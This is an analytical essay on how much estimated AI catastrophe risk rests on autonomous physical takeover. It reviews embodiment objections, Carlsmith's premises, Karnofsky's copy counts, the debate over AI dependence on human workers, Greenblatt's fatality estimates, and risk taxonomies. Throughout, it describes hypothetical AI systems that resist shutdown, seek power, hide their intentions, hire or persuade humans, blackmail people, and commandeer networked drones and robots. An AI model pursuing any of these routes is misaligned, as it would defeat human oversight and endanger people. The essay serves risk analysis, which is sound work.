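# How Much Estimated AI Catastrophe Risk Depends on Autonomous Physical Takeover

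## What does the embodiment objection say AI cannot do?

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes, or helps people to cause, harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea for decades, and it reached a wide public in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sorts the extinction scenarios in this literature into two groups. In one, accidents or malicious people do the damage with AI's help, for instance by creating a new pathogen. In the other, AI systems adopt goals that clash with human interests and escape control.

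Proponents of the embodiment objection hold that people overstate the risk of AI catastrophe because AI systems lack a living or acting body. A chatbot is a program running on computers in a building that people own, power and can switch off. The objection raises the question of how much of the risk goes away if AI has no body.

Critics disagree about what AI cannot do without a body. According to the *intelligence version* of the objection, general intelligence needs a body, so a disembodied machine will never be clever enough to be dangerous. According to the *motivation version*, only living, vulnerable bodies have goals of their own, so a clever machine will not seek power. According to the *physical-reach version*, AI, however clever, cannot seize or hold the physical world because it has no hands. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two. No known expert survey asks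 directly how likely a takeover by robots is, so any estimate of how much the objection reduces catastrophe risk has to be a range based on stated assumptions.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Writers on both sides of the debate use terms for disaster loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found that some, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who takes the risk very seriously, apparently use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms.

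Forecasting tournaments usually define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people. Other assessments use a far lower threshold of more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded the financial threshold in 2005. Extinction means that no humans remain, although some forecasting questions also count a collapse to fewer than 5,000 survivors.

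An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term to cover extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve it for extinction, since most of the public argument is about that.

The same event can count as a catastrophe under one of these thresholds and not under another. If AI systems took lasting control but kept everyone fed and alive, that would meet Ord's definition but not the 10% threshold. A cyberattack that cost 200 billion dollars and killed nobody would meet the lowest threshold but fall far short of the others. A critic who argues that a bodiless AI could never kill everyone has therefore not addressed most of what the word "catastrophe" covers.

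### The intelligence version: no body, no general intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave this version its best-known form. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies that lead AI researchers to overconfident predictions, the fourth being the belief that "intelligence is all in the brain". She traces it to the view that the mind is a computer that takes in information, processes it and produces behaviour, with the body serving only for input and output. She argues that almost all AI research has assumed something like this, and that it leads people to expect human-level AI once hardware matches the brain's computing capacity.

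Mitchell's evidence against the picture comes from research on embodied cognition, the view that brain and body think together. Neuroscientists have found that the neural structures behind cognition have many links to those that control the senses and movement. Psychologists and linguists have found that many, perhaps all, abstract concepts rest on bodily models, which show up in the physical metaphors of everyday language. Mitchell adds that people's emotions, desires, sense of self and common sense seem to form one tightly connected system.

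Mitchell then turns to the thought experiments behind much of the worry about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human level in virtually every field. Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system that uses up the Earth's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. Stuart Russell imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide levels by reducing the human population to zero. Both rely on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. Mitchell objects that these machines are supposed to be brilliant but lack basic common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports separating the two. If she is right, either the machine never becomes that intelligent, or it also acquires the common sense that would stop it. She seems to lean toward the second. In a 2024 interview quoted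 by Swoboda and colleagues, she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

The objection is weakest where it generalizes from people to all possible minds, because every finding Mitchell cites concerns human beings. She concludes only that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated, which puts a burden of proof on Bostrom and Russell but does not show that they are wrong.

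The most direct reply is that critics credit the body with what grounding does. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) describe grounding as the mechanism that gives symbols consistent meaning by tying them to things outside the symbols. They define intelligence as having four properties and ask whether each one needs a body.

- *Motivation* needs a ranking of better and worse states. That ranking must come from something outside the symbols, but the something need not be physical.
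- *Prediction* does not even need grounding, since language models predict human text very well from its statistics.
- *Understanding of causes* needs interaction, because an agent learns what its actions change by acting. A digital environment with consistent rules will do.
- *Learning from experience* needs feedback and a way to improve on it. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both, with no body.

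They then describe an agent that lives on a server, reads and writes its own files, and has been told to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It sells code fixes and data processing, builds small paid software tools, compares the returns, and expands whatever pays best. A cooperative human moves the money and gets past identity checks, but only on the agent's instructions.

Much of this conclusion follows from the definition, as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. They treat the ability to create new goals autonomously as a human trait and leave it out of intelligence. The biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, includes this ability in his definition, and so concludes that true general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from algorithms. The two sides could agree on every fact about a given machine and still disagree about whether to call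 it intelligent. The label matters little for catastrophe risk, which depends on whether the machine can plan, write software, persuade people and make money.

A second reply carries weight because its author is sympathetic to the objection. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), an attorney writing across law, economics and cognitive science, lists embodiment among 23 structural constraints on artificial general intelligence. He takes seriously evidence such as the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who kept their logical reasoning but made systematically poor decisions after losing access to bodily signals. He also argues that putting current models into robots does not meet the constraint, because those robots get most of their concepts from internet text and images and add movement afterwards, the reverse of how a child develops. Even so, he judges that the strong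 claim, that a disembodied system cannot reach general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the moderate claim that bodily experience supplies some cognitive structures that language training alone cannot.

The moderate claim does little to reduce the risk. A system might lack a child's feel for weight and balance and still find flaws in software or draft a persuasive message. Heylighen (2026) acknowledges in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI systems without bodies have already proved and disproved mathematical conjectures. But he regards mathematics as a closed world and doubts that extra reasoning power helps as much in open, uncertain ones. That doubt is about how much can be predicted from the available data, and it would also apply to an AI with a body.

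### The motivation version: no life, no goals

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is mainly concerned with a different question, whether an AI would want anything. His argument belongs with *enactivism*, which holds that minds grow out of the activity of living beings. Its central term is *autopoiesis*, Greek for self-production. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the standard account, in which organisms actively sustain their own organisation, so the world matters to them according to whether it helps or threatens their survival.

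Heylighen builds on this by comparing AI systems with living things. An organism must keep taking in energy and repairing itself, or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given organisms internal mechanisms that steer them away from danger in advance, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The urge to dominate also evolved, because organisms that competed for scarce resources developed a drive to acquire them and keep rivals away. AI systems did not evolve this way. Engineers and staff keep the electricity flowing to a data centre, and if it stopped, the AI would stop too, without trying to restore it. Users give it its goals, and developers and markets select it for usefulness. Heylighen concludes that we can dismiss scenarios in which a selfish AI tries to overpower humanity.

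Jaeger makes a similar argument from biology. An organism's first goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas an algorithm's goals "are ultimately always imposed from outside". The philosopher Barry Smith was blunter in an interview with Digital Trends, saying that machines cannot have an evil will because they cannot have a will at all.

In the motivation version, a robot would not count as having a body. Heylighen points out that robots are made of hard, inert material and need nothing but a charged battery, and Jaeger denies agency to algorithms even inside robotic hardware. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, explain why with the example of a phone. Designers can program a phone to send increasingly urgent warnings as its battery drains, but nothing is at stake for the phone, which will work just as well when somebody plugs it in tomorrow. By their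 standard, a program that cannot move through space might, under the right conditions, be *more* embodied than a walking, talking robot. The motivation and physical-reach versions therefore mean different things by "body," and progress in robotics bears only on the physical-reach version.

The usual answer is that a machine does not need a goal of its own to seek power, because a goal someone else gave it is enough. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. In the standard example, given by Swoboda and colleagues, an AI that ceases to exist cannot finish its task, so a capable system has a reason to resist being shut down, whatever the task is and whoever set it. Ma and Narayanan make the related point that survival is just one of the difficult, long-running goals that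 could demand intelligence.

Heylighen has two answers to this. The first is that language models continue a text with steps that human writing makes plausible. Because human writing is full of ordinary decency, a model asked to design a paperclip factory will never propose feeding people into it. The second is the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining every possibly relevant chain of events. A machine that tried to remove all obstacles to its goal would have to consider termites, sunspots, rust and every living person, along with every way of dealing with each, and no computer could finish doing so.

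The second answer works only against a perfect optimiser, but an AI could be dangerous without being one. People pursue money and office without listing every obstacle, using the same rules of thumb that Heylighen says make intelligence possible. The first answer conflicts with one of his own examples. He warns that an AI trying to save a user from dismissal might dig up incriminating evidence on the boss and use it for blackmail. He thinks trained-in restrictions can prevent obvious cases, but grants that users may get around them. If blackmail can be a plausible means to a harmless end, so can gathering money, access or influence. This does not show that a takeover is likely, but it does mean that the absence of a survival instinct cannot rule one out.

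The philosophical premise is also less settled than Heylighen's conclusion suggests. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a split among enactivists. Strict accounts tie autonomy to metabolism and tend to deny that present machines have it, while "soft" accounts allow artificial forms of self-maintenance that need not copy biology. A reader could accept that goals come from self-maintenance and still expect engineers to build a machine that maintains itself.

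### The physical-reach version: no hands, no takeover

Members of the public raise this version most readily. The online post *meta alignment communication wack a mole*, written for people who explain AI risk to others, gives the typical question: wouldn't a program on a computer need arms and legs, nuclear weapons and perhaps an army to kill everybody? The factual premise is also common among technologists. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing about the promise of robotics, contrast robots with digital AI, which they say acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

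Blair Fix makes one of the firmest statements of the argument in *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023). Fix writes that minds cannot exist without bodies and that only eons of evolution are known to have produced bodies that sustain themselves. Every AI runs on machinery that people maintain. Without a body that can sustain and copy itself, Fix argues, an AI poses "precisely zero" existential risk, and the worst that can happen is that a program misbehaves and somebody pulls the plug.

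The embodiment objection contains two claims. The first, about *reach*, is that an AI cannot act on the world. The second, about *dependence*, is that an AI cannot last without people to run its power stations and make its chips. These claims need separate answers because an AI could have plenty of reach and still depend on people.

The claim about reach does not hold in general. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), calls the objection "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" and answers that anyone with an internet connection can affect the world through hired help, digital money, connected devices, infrastructure or DNA synthesis. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how an AI agent can use online labour platforms to find a person, send instructions and pay on completion, and notes that one platform, RentAHuman, exists so that AI agents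 can hire people. Through the people it hires, an agent can drive cars, move objects and deal with others face to face.

The limits of such hiring are uncertain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a body as one channel of influence alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. It also cautions that experiments in which language models use software tools do not establish that AI can act without limits or run critical infrastructure reliably. Finding a courier for an afternoon is much easier than finding people who will knowingly help to overthrow a government, and a worker who grows suspicious can go to the police.

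The claim about dependence is harder to answer. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar claim, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Its proponents say that a superintelligence would have to pass several points at which people could stop it: people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to turn it off. Blake Richards and co-authors, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, add that an AI would see that it needs people, much as people need the plants that make oxygen, and would try to preserve them.

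Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would be more capable than these checkpoints imply. It could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, break into military networks through unknown software flaws and store copies of itself in many places. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would hurt everyone. This is a fair answer to anyone who grants that a superintelligence exists, as the checkpoint argument does, but it is weaker against someone who doubts that, since most of the reply follows from the definition of superintelligence. The reply also lists no ability that would keep a power station running without workers.

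So AI's dependence on human labour protects people better against extinction than against loss of control. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that cannot replace human labour stays vulnerable, because it needs a constant supply of electricity and humans do not. Such an AI would have good reason to keep its workers alive, but its dependence would give it no reason to leave them in charge. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people would not notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk from AI, though he worried mainly about people who would use it maliciously.

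### Two meanings of takeover

Much of the disagreement about whether an AI needs hands to take over comes from an ambiguity in the word "takeover". *Misaligned takeover* means that AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend take lasting control from humans by any means, including money, software and persuading people. *Autonomous physical takeover* is the part of misaligned takeover in which the AI systems win or hold control through physical force or machines they direct themselves. Seizing a country with a fleet of drones the AI commands would be an autonomous physical takeover. If an AI instead gained control of the banks, paid its helpers and made itself indispensable to ministers who signed whatever it drafted, that would be a misaligned takeover but not an autonomous physical one.

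The three versions of the objection remove different amounts of this risk. If the strong form of the intelligence version were true, no AI would be capable enough for either kind of takeover. The motivation version would also remove both kinds if it ruled out seeking power to serve a borrowed goal. The physical-reach version can remove only the narrow category, plus whatever share of the rest would need machines at some later stage. It doesn't affect the cases of the banker and the ministers. On its face, none of the three rules out people using AI to hurt one another.

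Critics who picture catastrophe as a single chain of events can miss that other chains could lead to the same end. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, describe sceptics who list the conditions that must all hold before AI threatens humanity and argue that the failure of any one would prevent catastrophe. That reasoning is sound for a single chain, but when there are several, breaking a link in one removes only that chain's share of the risk.

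The versions of the embodiment objection would lower a risk estimate by different amounts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, assigns half of it to misaligned takeover, and thinks a fifth of those takeovers would be autonomous and physical. If she completely accepted the intelligence or the motivation version and left her other estimates alone, her total would fall to 5%. If she accepted only the physical-reach version, it would fall to 9%, assuming that an AI without machines of its own would give up. If the AI turned to bribery or persuasion instead, some of that risk would move to another category, and her total would fall by less than a point.

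## What would an autonomous physical takeover require, and which steps need robots?

The physical-reach version of the objection is strongest at the point in a takeover where an AI could get no further without robots. Finding that point requires breaking the takeover argument into steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, splits the argument into six premises. It gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

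### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what would follow from gaining power over people. A system could have all three properties without having a body.

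Multiplying the six probabilities gave him about 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises. He treats all these numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

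Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, to assess the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists their median estimates beside Carlsmith's own.

| Premise (by 2070, given those above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Role of physical action |
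|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% | None |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | None |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | None |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Possible but unnecessary |
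| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | Some hold on the physical world |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | None (a value judgement) |
| All six | about 5% | 1% | |

Only the disempowerment premise assumes that AI has some control over the physical world. AI could cause a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, by wrecking software or financial systems. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous systems, but much less worried about what those systems would achieve. Multiplying their median estimates gives roughly a 10% chance of the trillion-dollar damage but only about a 0.5% chance that humanity is disempowered.

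A supporter of the physical-reach version would expect that pattern, but forecasters who simply trust people to notice and correct a misbehaving system would also give low numbers there. We can't tell from the medians which reason the forecasters had.

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so whatever fraction of the disempowerment premise depends on robots, the same fraction of his total does too. If half of his 40% for that premise depended on robots, so would half of his 5% total.

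Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could decide whether a power-seeking system succeeds, and most of them concern information, money or people. They include hacking, secrecy, acquiring computing power, paying or persuading humans, and shaping politics. Two directly concern machines, control of automated infrastructure and the capacity for destruction. He expects automated factories, vehicles and power grids to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers. He singles out general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing because they would let an AI build things nobody had built for it.

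He also acknowledges that some research needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, that manufacturing on any scale is hard to hide, and that the world's infrastructure is designed for human use. Still, he says an AI's main route to power could be largely peaceful, through selling goods and services that people want.

### Karnofsky's population of remote workers

Carlsmith warns that a system better than any single person would not necessarily beat the best human organisations with the best technology. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answers with numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he leaves aside whether AIs would want to attack humanity and asks whether they could win. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He doesn't assume superintelligence, only AI that can do anything a person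 working remotely from a computer could do.

Karnofsky's calculation starts from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing an AI of roughly human ability would need. He assumes 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. So whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

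The AI copies would number more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money, rent more hardware and research cheaper ways to run themselves, which Karnofsky thinks could quickly increase their number to billions.

His figure of 300 million copies assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate of Cotra's report. Using that central estimate with the same training run would cut the number to 30 million. For comparison, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares put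 little weight on comparing numbers of instances with numbers of people, since they doubt that one instance will ever be much like one person.

Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could still be dangerous because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we should worry about those humans, and so we should worry about disembodied AIs as well.

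The analogy works for reach but is weaker on safety from attack. The people on the other planet have their own food and power, and nobody on Earth can switch them off, whereas AIs would run in data centres on Earth that belong to somebody else.

In an appendix, Karnofsky addresses how AIs without bodies could defeat humanity. He thinks they would need at least one "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers without fear of shutdown. Human allies might own it on paper, a government might protect it under some bargain, or the AIs might hide it within the systems of the company that runs them. From there, he expects them to build factories, robots and weapons, or to gain control of other people's. This is a good answer to the objection that a program is stuck inside its computer. But it also concedes a good deal to the view that takeover depends on physical reach, because Karnofsky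 means defeat by force, which still depends on hardware in the end.

### Four stages and what each one needs

A complete takeover would involve gaining resources, disabling resistance, holding power and, at the extreme, running an economy without people. Some of these stages need only the computers that the AI already runs on. Others need human labor, or machines that people have already built and connected to networks. The most demanding stages need the AI to have its own machines, which it could build, repair and replace without human help.

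| Stage | Software alone | Human hands | Existing networked machines | Machines of the AI's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining resources | Earning money, making copies, persuading people | Signing leases, maintaining servers | Data centres | Unnecessary |
| Disabling resistance | Secrecy, hacking, political influence | Allies in governments, armies and companies | Weapons and infrastructure already under computer control | Useful if allies and captured systems fall short |
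| Holding power | Surveillance, making itself indispensable | Officials, police and soldiers who keep obeying | Surveillance and weapons systems | Necessary if people stop obeying |
| Running an economy without people | Planning and design | None, by definition | Plants that are already automated | Necessary throughout |

A takeover using captured drones or purpose-built robots would count as an autonomous physical takeover, because in both cases the AI directs the machines used to take over. Renting a server does not count, because all software runs on some machine, and counting it would make every takeover physical.

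Gaining resources is the stage of a takeover that least requires robots. Investors and software companies already make fortunes with little physical work, and an AI could hire people for whatever physical tasks remain.

Disabling resistance is harder to classify, because whether it needs robots depends on what people will have automated by then. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a forum post named partly after the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, argues that a hostile AI would not need exotic inventions. People would have deployed drones and robots widely for profit and national defence, and a good enough strategist could turn them against their owners. One reader objected in the comments that this was a case for regulating dangerous machines, not intelligence as such. He argued that the plan would stall if people kept real control over weapons and robot factories, or if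 no single AI commanded them all. He allowed that an extremely persuasive AI might get around such control, but thought this far from automatic. Whether a lack of physical reach would stop an AI at this step therefore depends partly on policy, since it depends on how well people keep these machines out of an AI's control.

An AI could hold power without robots by relying on officials, police and soldiers, as dictators do, provided that enough of them found it worthwhile to obey. Robots would make such rule safer for the AI, because they do not go on strike or change sides. Carlsmith's premise, however, requires humanity to lose power *permanently*, which is much harder to achieve than a successful coup. An AI with only human enforcers would have to keep their loyalty, and that of their successors, for as long as its rule lasted, so robots seem more necessary the longer a takeover has to last.

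Running an economy without people is the only stage at which an AI has no substitute for its own machines. Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that an AI could leave out farming, medicine and film-making and automate only what it needs, such as computers, transport, mining and weapons. That shorter list still includes some of the heaviest physical work.

### If the workers die

The best argument for the physical-reach version is that an AI depends on human workers for its electricity and chips. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes this argument most fully. The writers, AI researchers at Google and two Montreal universities, grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. They argue that it would want to preserve humans because mining, global shipping, the trade in precious metals, power plants, chip factories,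 data-centre construction, the laying of internet cables and the logistics connecting them would all first have to run without us. They expect full automation to take a long time, because robots can't be copied almost instantly, as software can, and so robotics lacks the speed-up that copying gives to software.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something better. It would use our computers and take control of existing industrial machines, then use existing robots to build more efficient robot factories, continuing until it no longer needed people. They note that humans built a technological civilisation after starting with nothing on the savannah, whereas an AI would start with that civilisation in place.

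The reply is right that an AI might need people today without needing them for ever, but it gives weaker support for how long the change would take. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their estimate as a guess, and it assumes that a superintelligence would find the work fairly easy. They also accept that the AI would need the human economy to keep going in the meantime, so the AI would have to hide its intentions or already be in charge. Both sides in effect agree that any plan for extinction that leaves the AI running must first pass through a long period in which people are alive and working. They disagree over whether people could still stop it during that time.

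Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, reached a similar view. He and two colleagues tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he explained that they examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change. They judged that even a nuclear war using every existing warhead would probably leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction from the other two.

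Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without humans. It would need the last because scattered groups of people would survive the initial attack, and killing them would take further action after society had collapsed. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

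Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans, because once people have lost control they will probably not get it back. If so, needing human workers would delay extinction but not prevent it. This argument depends heavily on the loss of control being permanent, but while the AI still needed its workers, they could slow down, sabotage equipment or organise against it.

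The dependence argument applies only to the people whose labour an AI needs, and it might need far fewer people than are alive. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 Asterisk debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra asked how many humans a given population of AIs would need to sustain it, and whether those humans would need any expertise if the AI could tell them what to do. An AI that needed a hundred million labourers would have a reason to keep that many people alive, but this reason wouldn't extend to the other eight billion. A catastrophe of the size used in forecasting tournament questions could therefore happen without reducing the AI's supply of labour.

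The argument also depends on the AI looking after its own future, which fits poorly with the motivation version of the objection. A machine with no stake in its own survival has one less reason to spare the staff of a power station. An AI might also destroy its own support by mistake. Richards and colleagues themselves accept that building flawed and not very intelligent AI into autonomous nuclear weapons could have drastic consequences.

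In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. Critics who say that AI cannot kill everyone while it needs power-station crews could not make that argument about such a population. For now, Cotra agrees with them. In the Asterisk debate she said that self-sufficiency seems to be a requirement for the full extinction of humanity, and called it a fairly late milestone. She thought it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee called that timeline "pretty unlikely". The date depends largely on how fast robots improve.

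### Losing power and losing lives

Disempowerment and extinction are different outcomes, and people who worry about AI do not all expect one to follow from the other. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, as expecting that we will permanently lose control of superintelligence if we build it without more robust alignment. He wrote only that "most people could die" if that happens.

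*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) also estimates that AI control is more likely than human extinction. It compares advanced AI with earlier cases that people have used as analogies, such as the impact of human intelligence or of corporations. Depending on how the cases are combined, the average chance of AI controlling the resources that humans now control is around 16% to 26%, while the average chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 is about 0.03% to 4%. These estimates depend a great deal on which comparisons are included, but the highest average for extinction is still only a quarter of the lowest for control.

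In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living on average, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Others repeat these estimates. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

His estimate also depends on his definitions. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and he excludes cases where they acquire it by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the bargain. He counts extinction only if AI takeover causes it within 300 years.

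He builds the figure from three causes of death. The largest is *industrial expansion*, in which AIs with full control grow their industry until it destroys the conditions people need to live. He gives this a 15% chance of causing extinction and expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. If expansion has not already killed everyone, he expects killing that helps the AIs take over or keep power to claim about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. AIs that want to kill people, or to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, add a 4% chance of extinction. Together, the three causes give a roughly 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about another quarter of humanity and brings the average death toll to half.

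The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how much the AIs would care about human survival. Greenblatt estimates that sparing humanity would probably delay them by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A slight preference for keeping people alive would therefore often be enough, and he thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have one, either from their own values or because others would reward them for it. A commenter on his post put the chance at no more than 10–15%. On that view, expansion alone would make extinction the normal result of a takeover.

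Industrial expansion is also the cause that depends most on robots, because an industry that grows after its human workers have died has to run itself. If such expansion were impossible and Greenblatt's other numbers stayed the same, the chance of extinction given takeover would fall from about 25% to about 10%, and average deaths would fall from half of humanity to a little under a third. Even 10% may be too high for an AI without robots, if Vermeer is right that extinction would require someone or something to reach the scattered survivors.

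But the other numbers might not stay the same. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to kill on a large scale during a takeover, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. But he also notes that AIs that still needed human allies might have reason to keep deaths down. So the lack of robots could make a takeover less likely but deadlier if it happened. His figures can't settle this because they are all conditional on a successful takeover.

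Of these outcomes, human extinction therefore depends most on robots, followed closely by a world that AIs run without any people. Permanent rule by force comes next, because human enforcers might eventually refuse. Mass deaths short of extinction depend on robots much less. Greenblatt points out that even failed bids for power could kill many people, and a war that an AI provoked between states would need only existing armies. A takeover depends on robots least if people keep running the power stations and most live much as before, but people can no longer decide anything that the AI opposes.

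## Where do AI risk taxonomies put physical takeover?

Researchers have published dozens of taxonomies of AI risk, which sort possible harms into categories so that governments, companies and auditors can use the same names for them. Six taxonomies that divide the risk in very different ways all lack a separate category for takeover by robots. They sort by the kind of harm, its cause, how fast it arrives or who wanted it, but never by whether the AI had a body. A takeover by robots therefore shares a category with takeovers that need no robots, and robots also appear in categories unrelated to takeover.

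### Six ways to divide the risk

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the largest scheme, sorts risks by type of harm. It combines existing taxonomies into one database, which held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by the March 2026 edition. Its 24 subdomains are grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety and failures of AI systems themselves. A takeover of any sort belongs in the last domain, under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The repository describes such an AI as one that might use manipulation, deception or knowledge of its own situation to seek power or spread copies of itself, but doesn't mention robots.

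*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts eight risks into three groups by cause. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. A robot takeover would be a loss of control, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

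They think that three things would have to come together for this to happen: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. They list seven relevant capabilities, none of them physical:

- acting and planning autonomously
- deceiving people
- inferring what people believe and want
- knowing about its own situation, for instance that it is undergoing a test
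- evading oversight
- persuading people
- copying and adapting itself

The list includes the physical world only as part of the AI's environment, when people connect an AI to an energy grid or allow it to make payments. It therefore offers little support for the physical-reach version of the objection, but it mostly covers how an AI would escape control rather than the later stages, when robots matter more.

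*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, groups these risks by source into malicious use, an AI race between companies or countries, organisational risks such as accidents at careless developers, and rogue AIs that escape control. An AI takeover, with or without robots, falls under rogue AIs. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh classifies existential risk from AI by how it unfolds over time. A *decisive* risk, such as a takeover using robots, arrives as one overwhelming event, while an *accumulative* risk builds up as smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers catastrophe.

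Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, comes closest to spelling out a physical takeover. He models six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each is a sequence of hazard, event and consequence. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it "creates bioweapons and build drones", and the consequence is human extinction.

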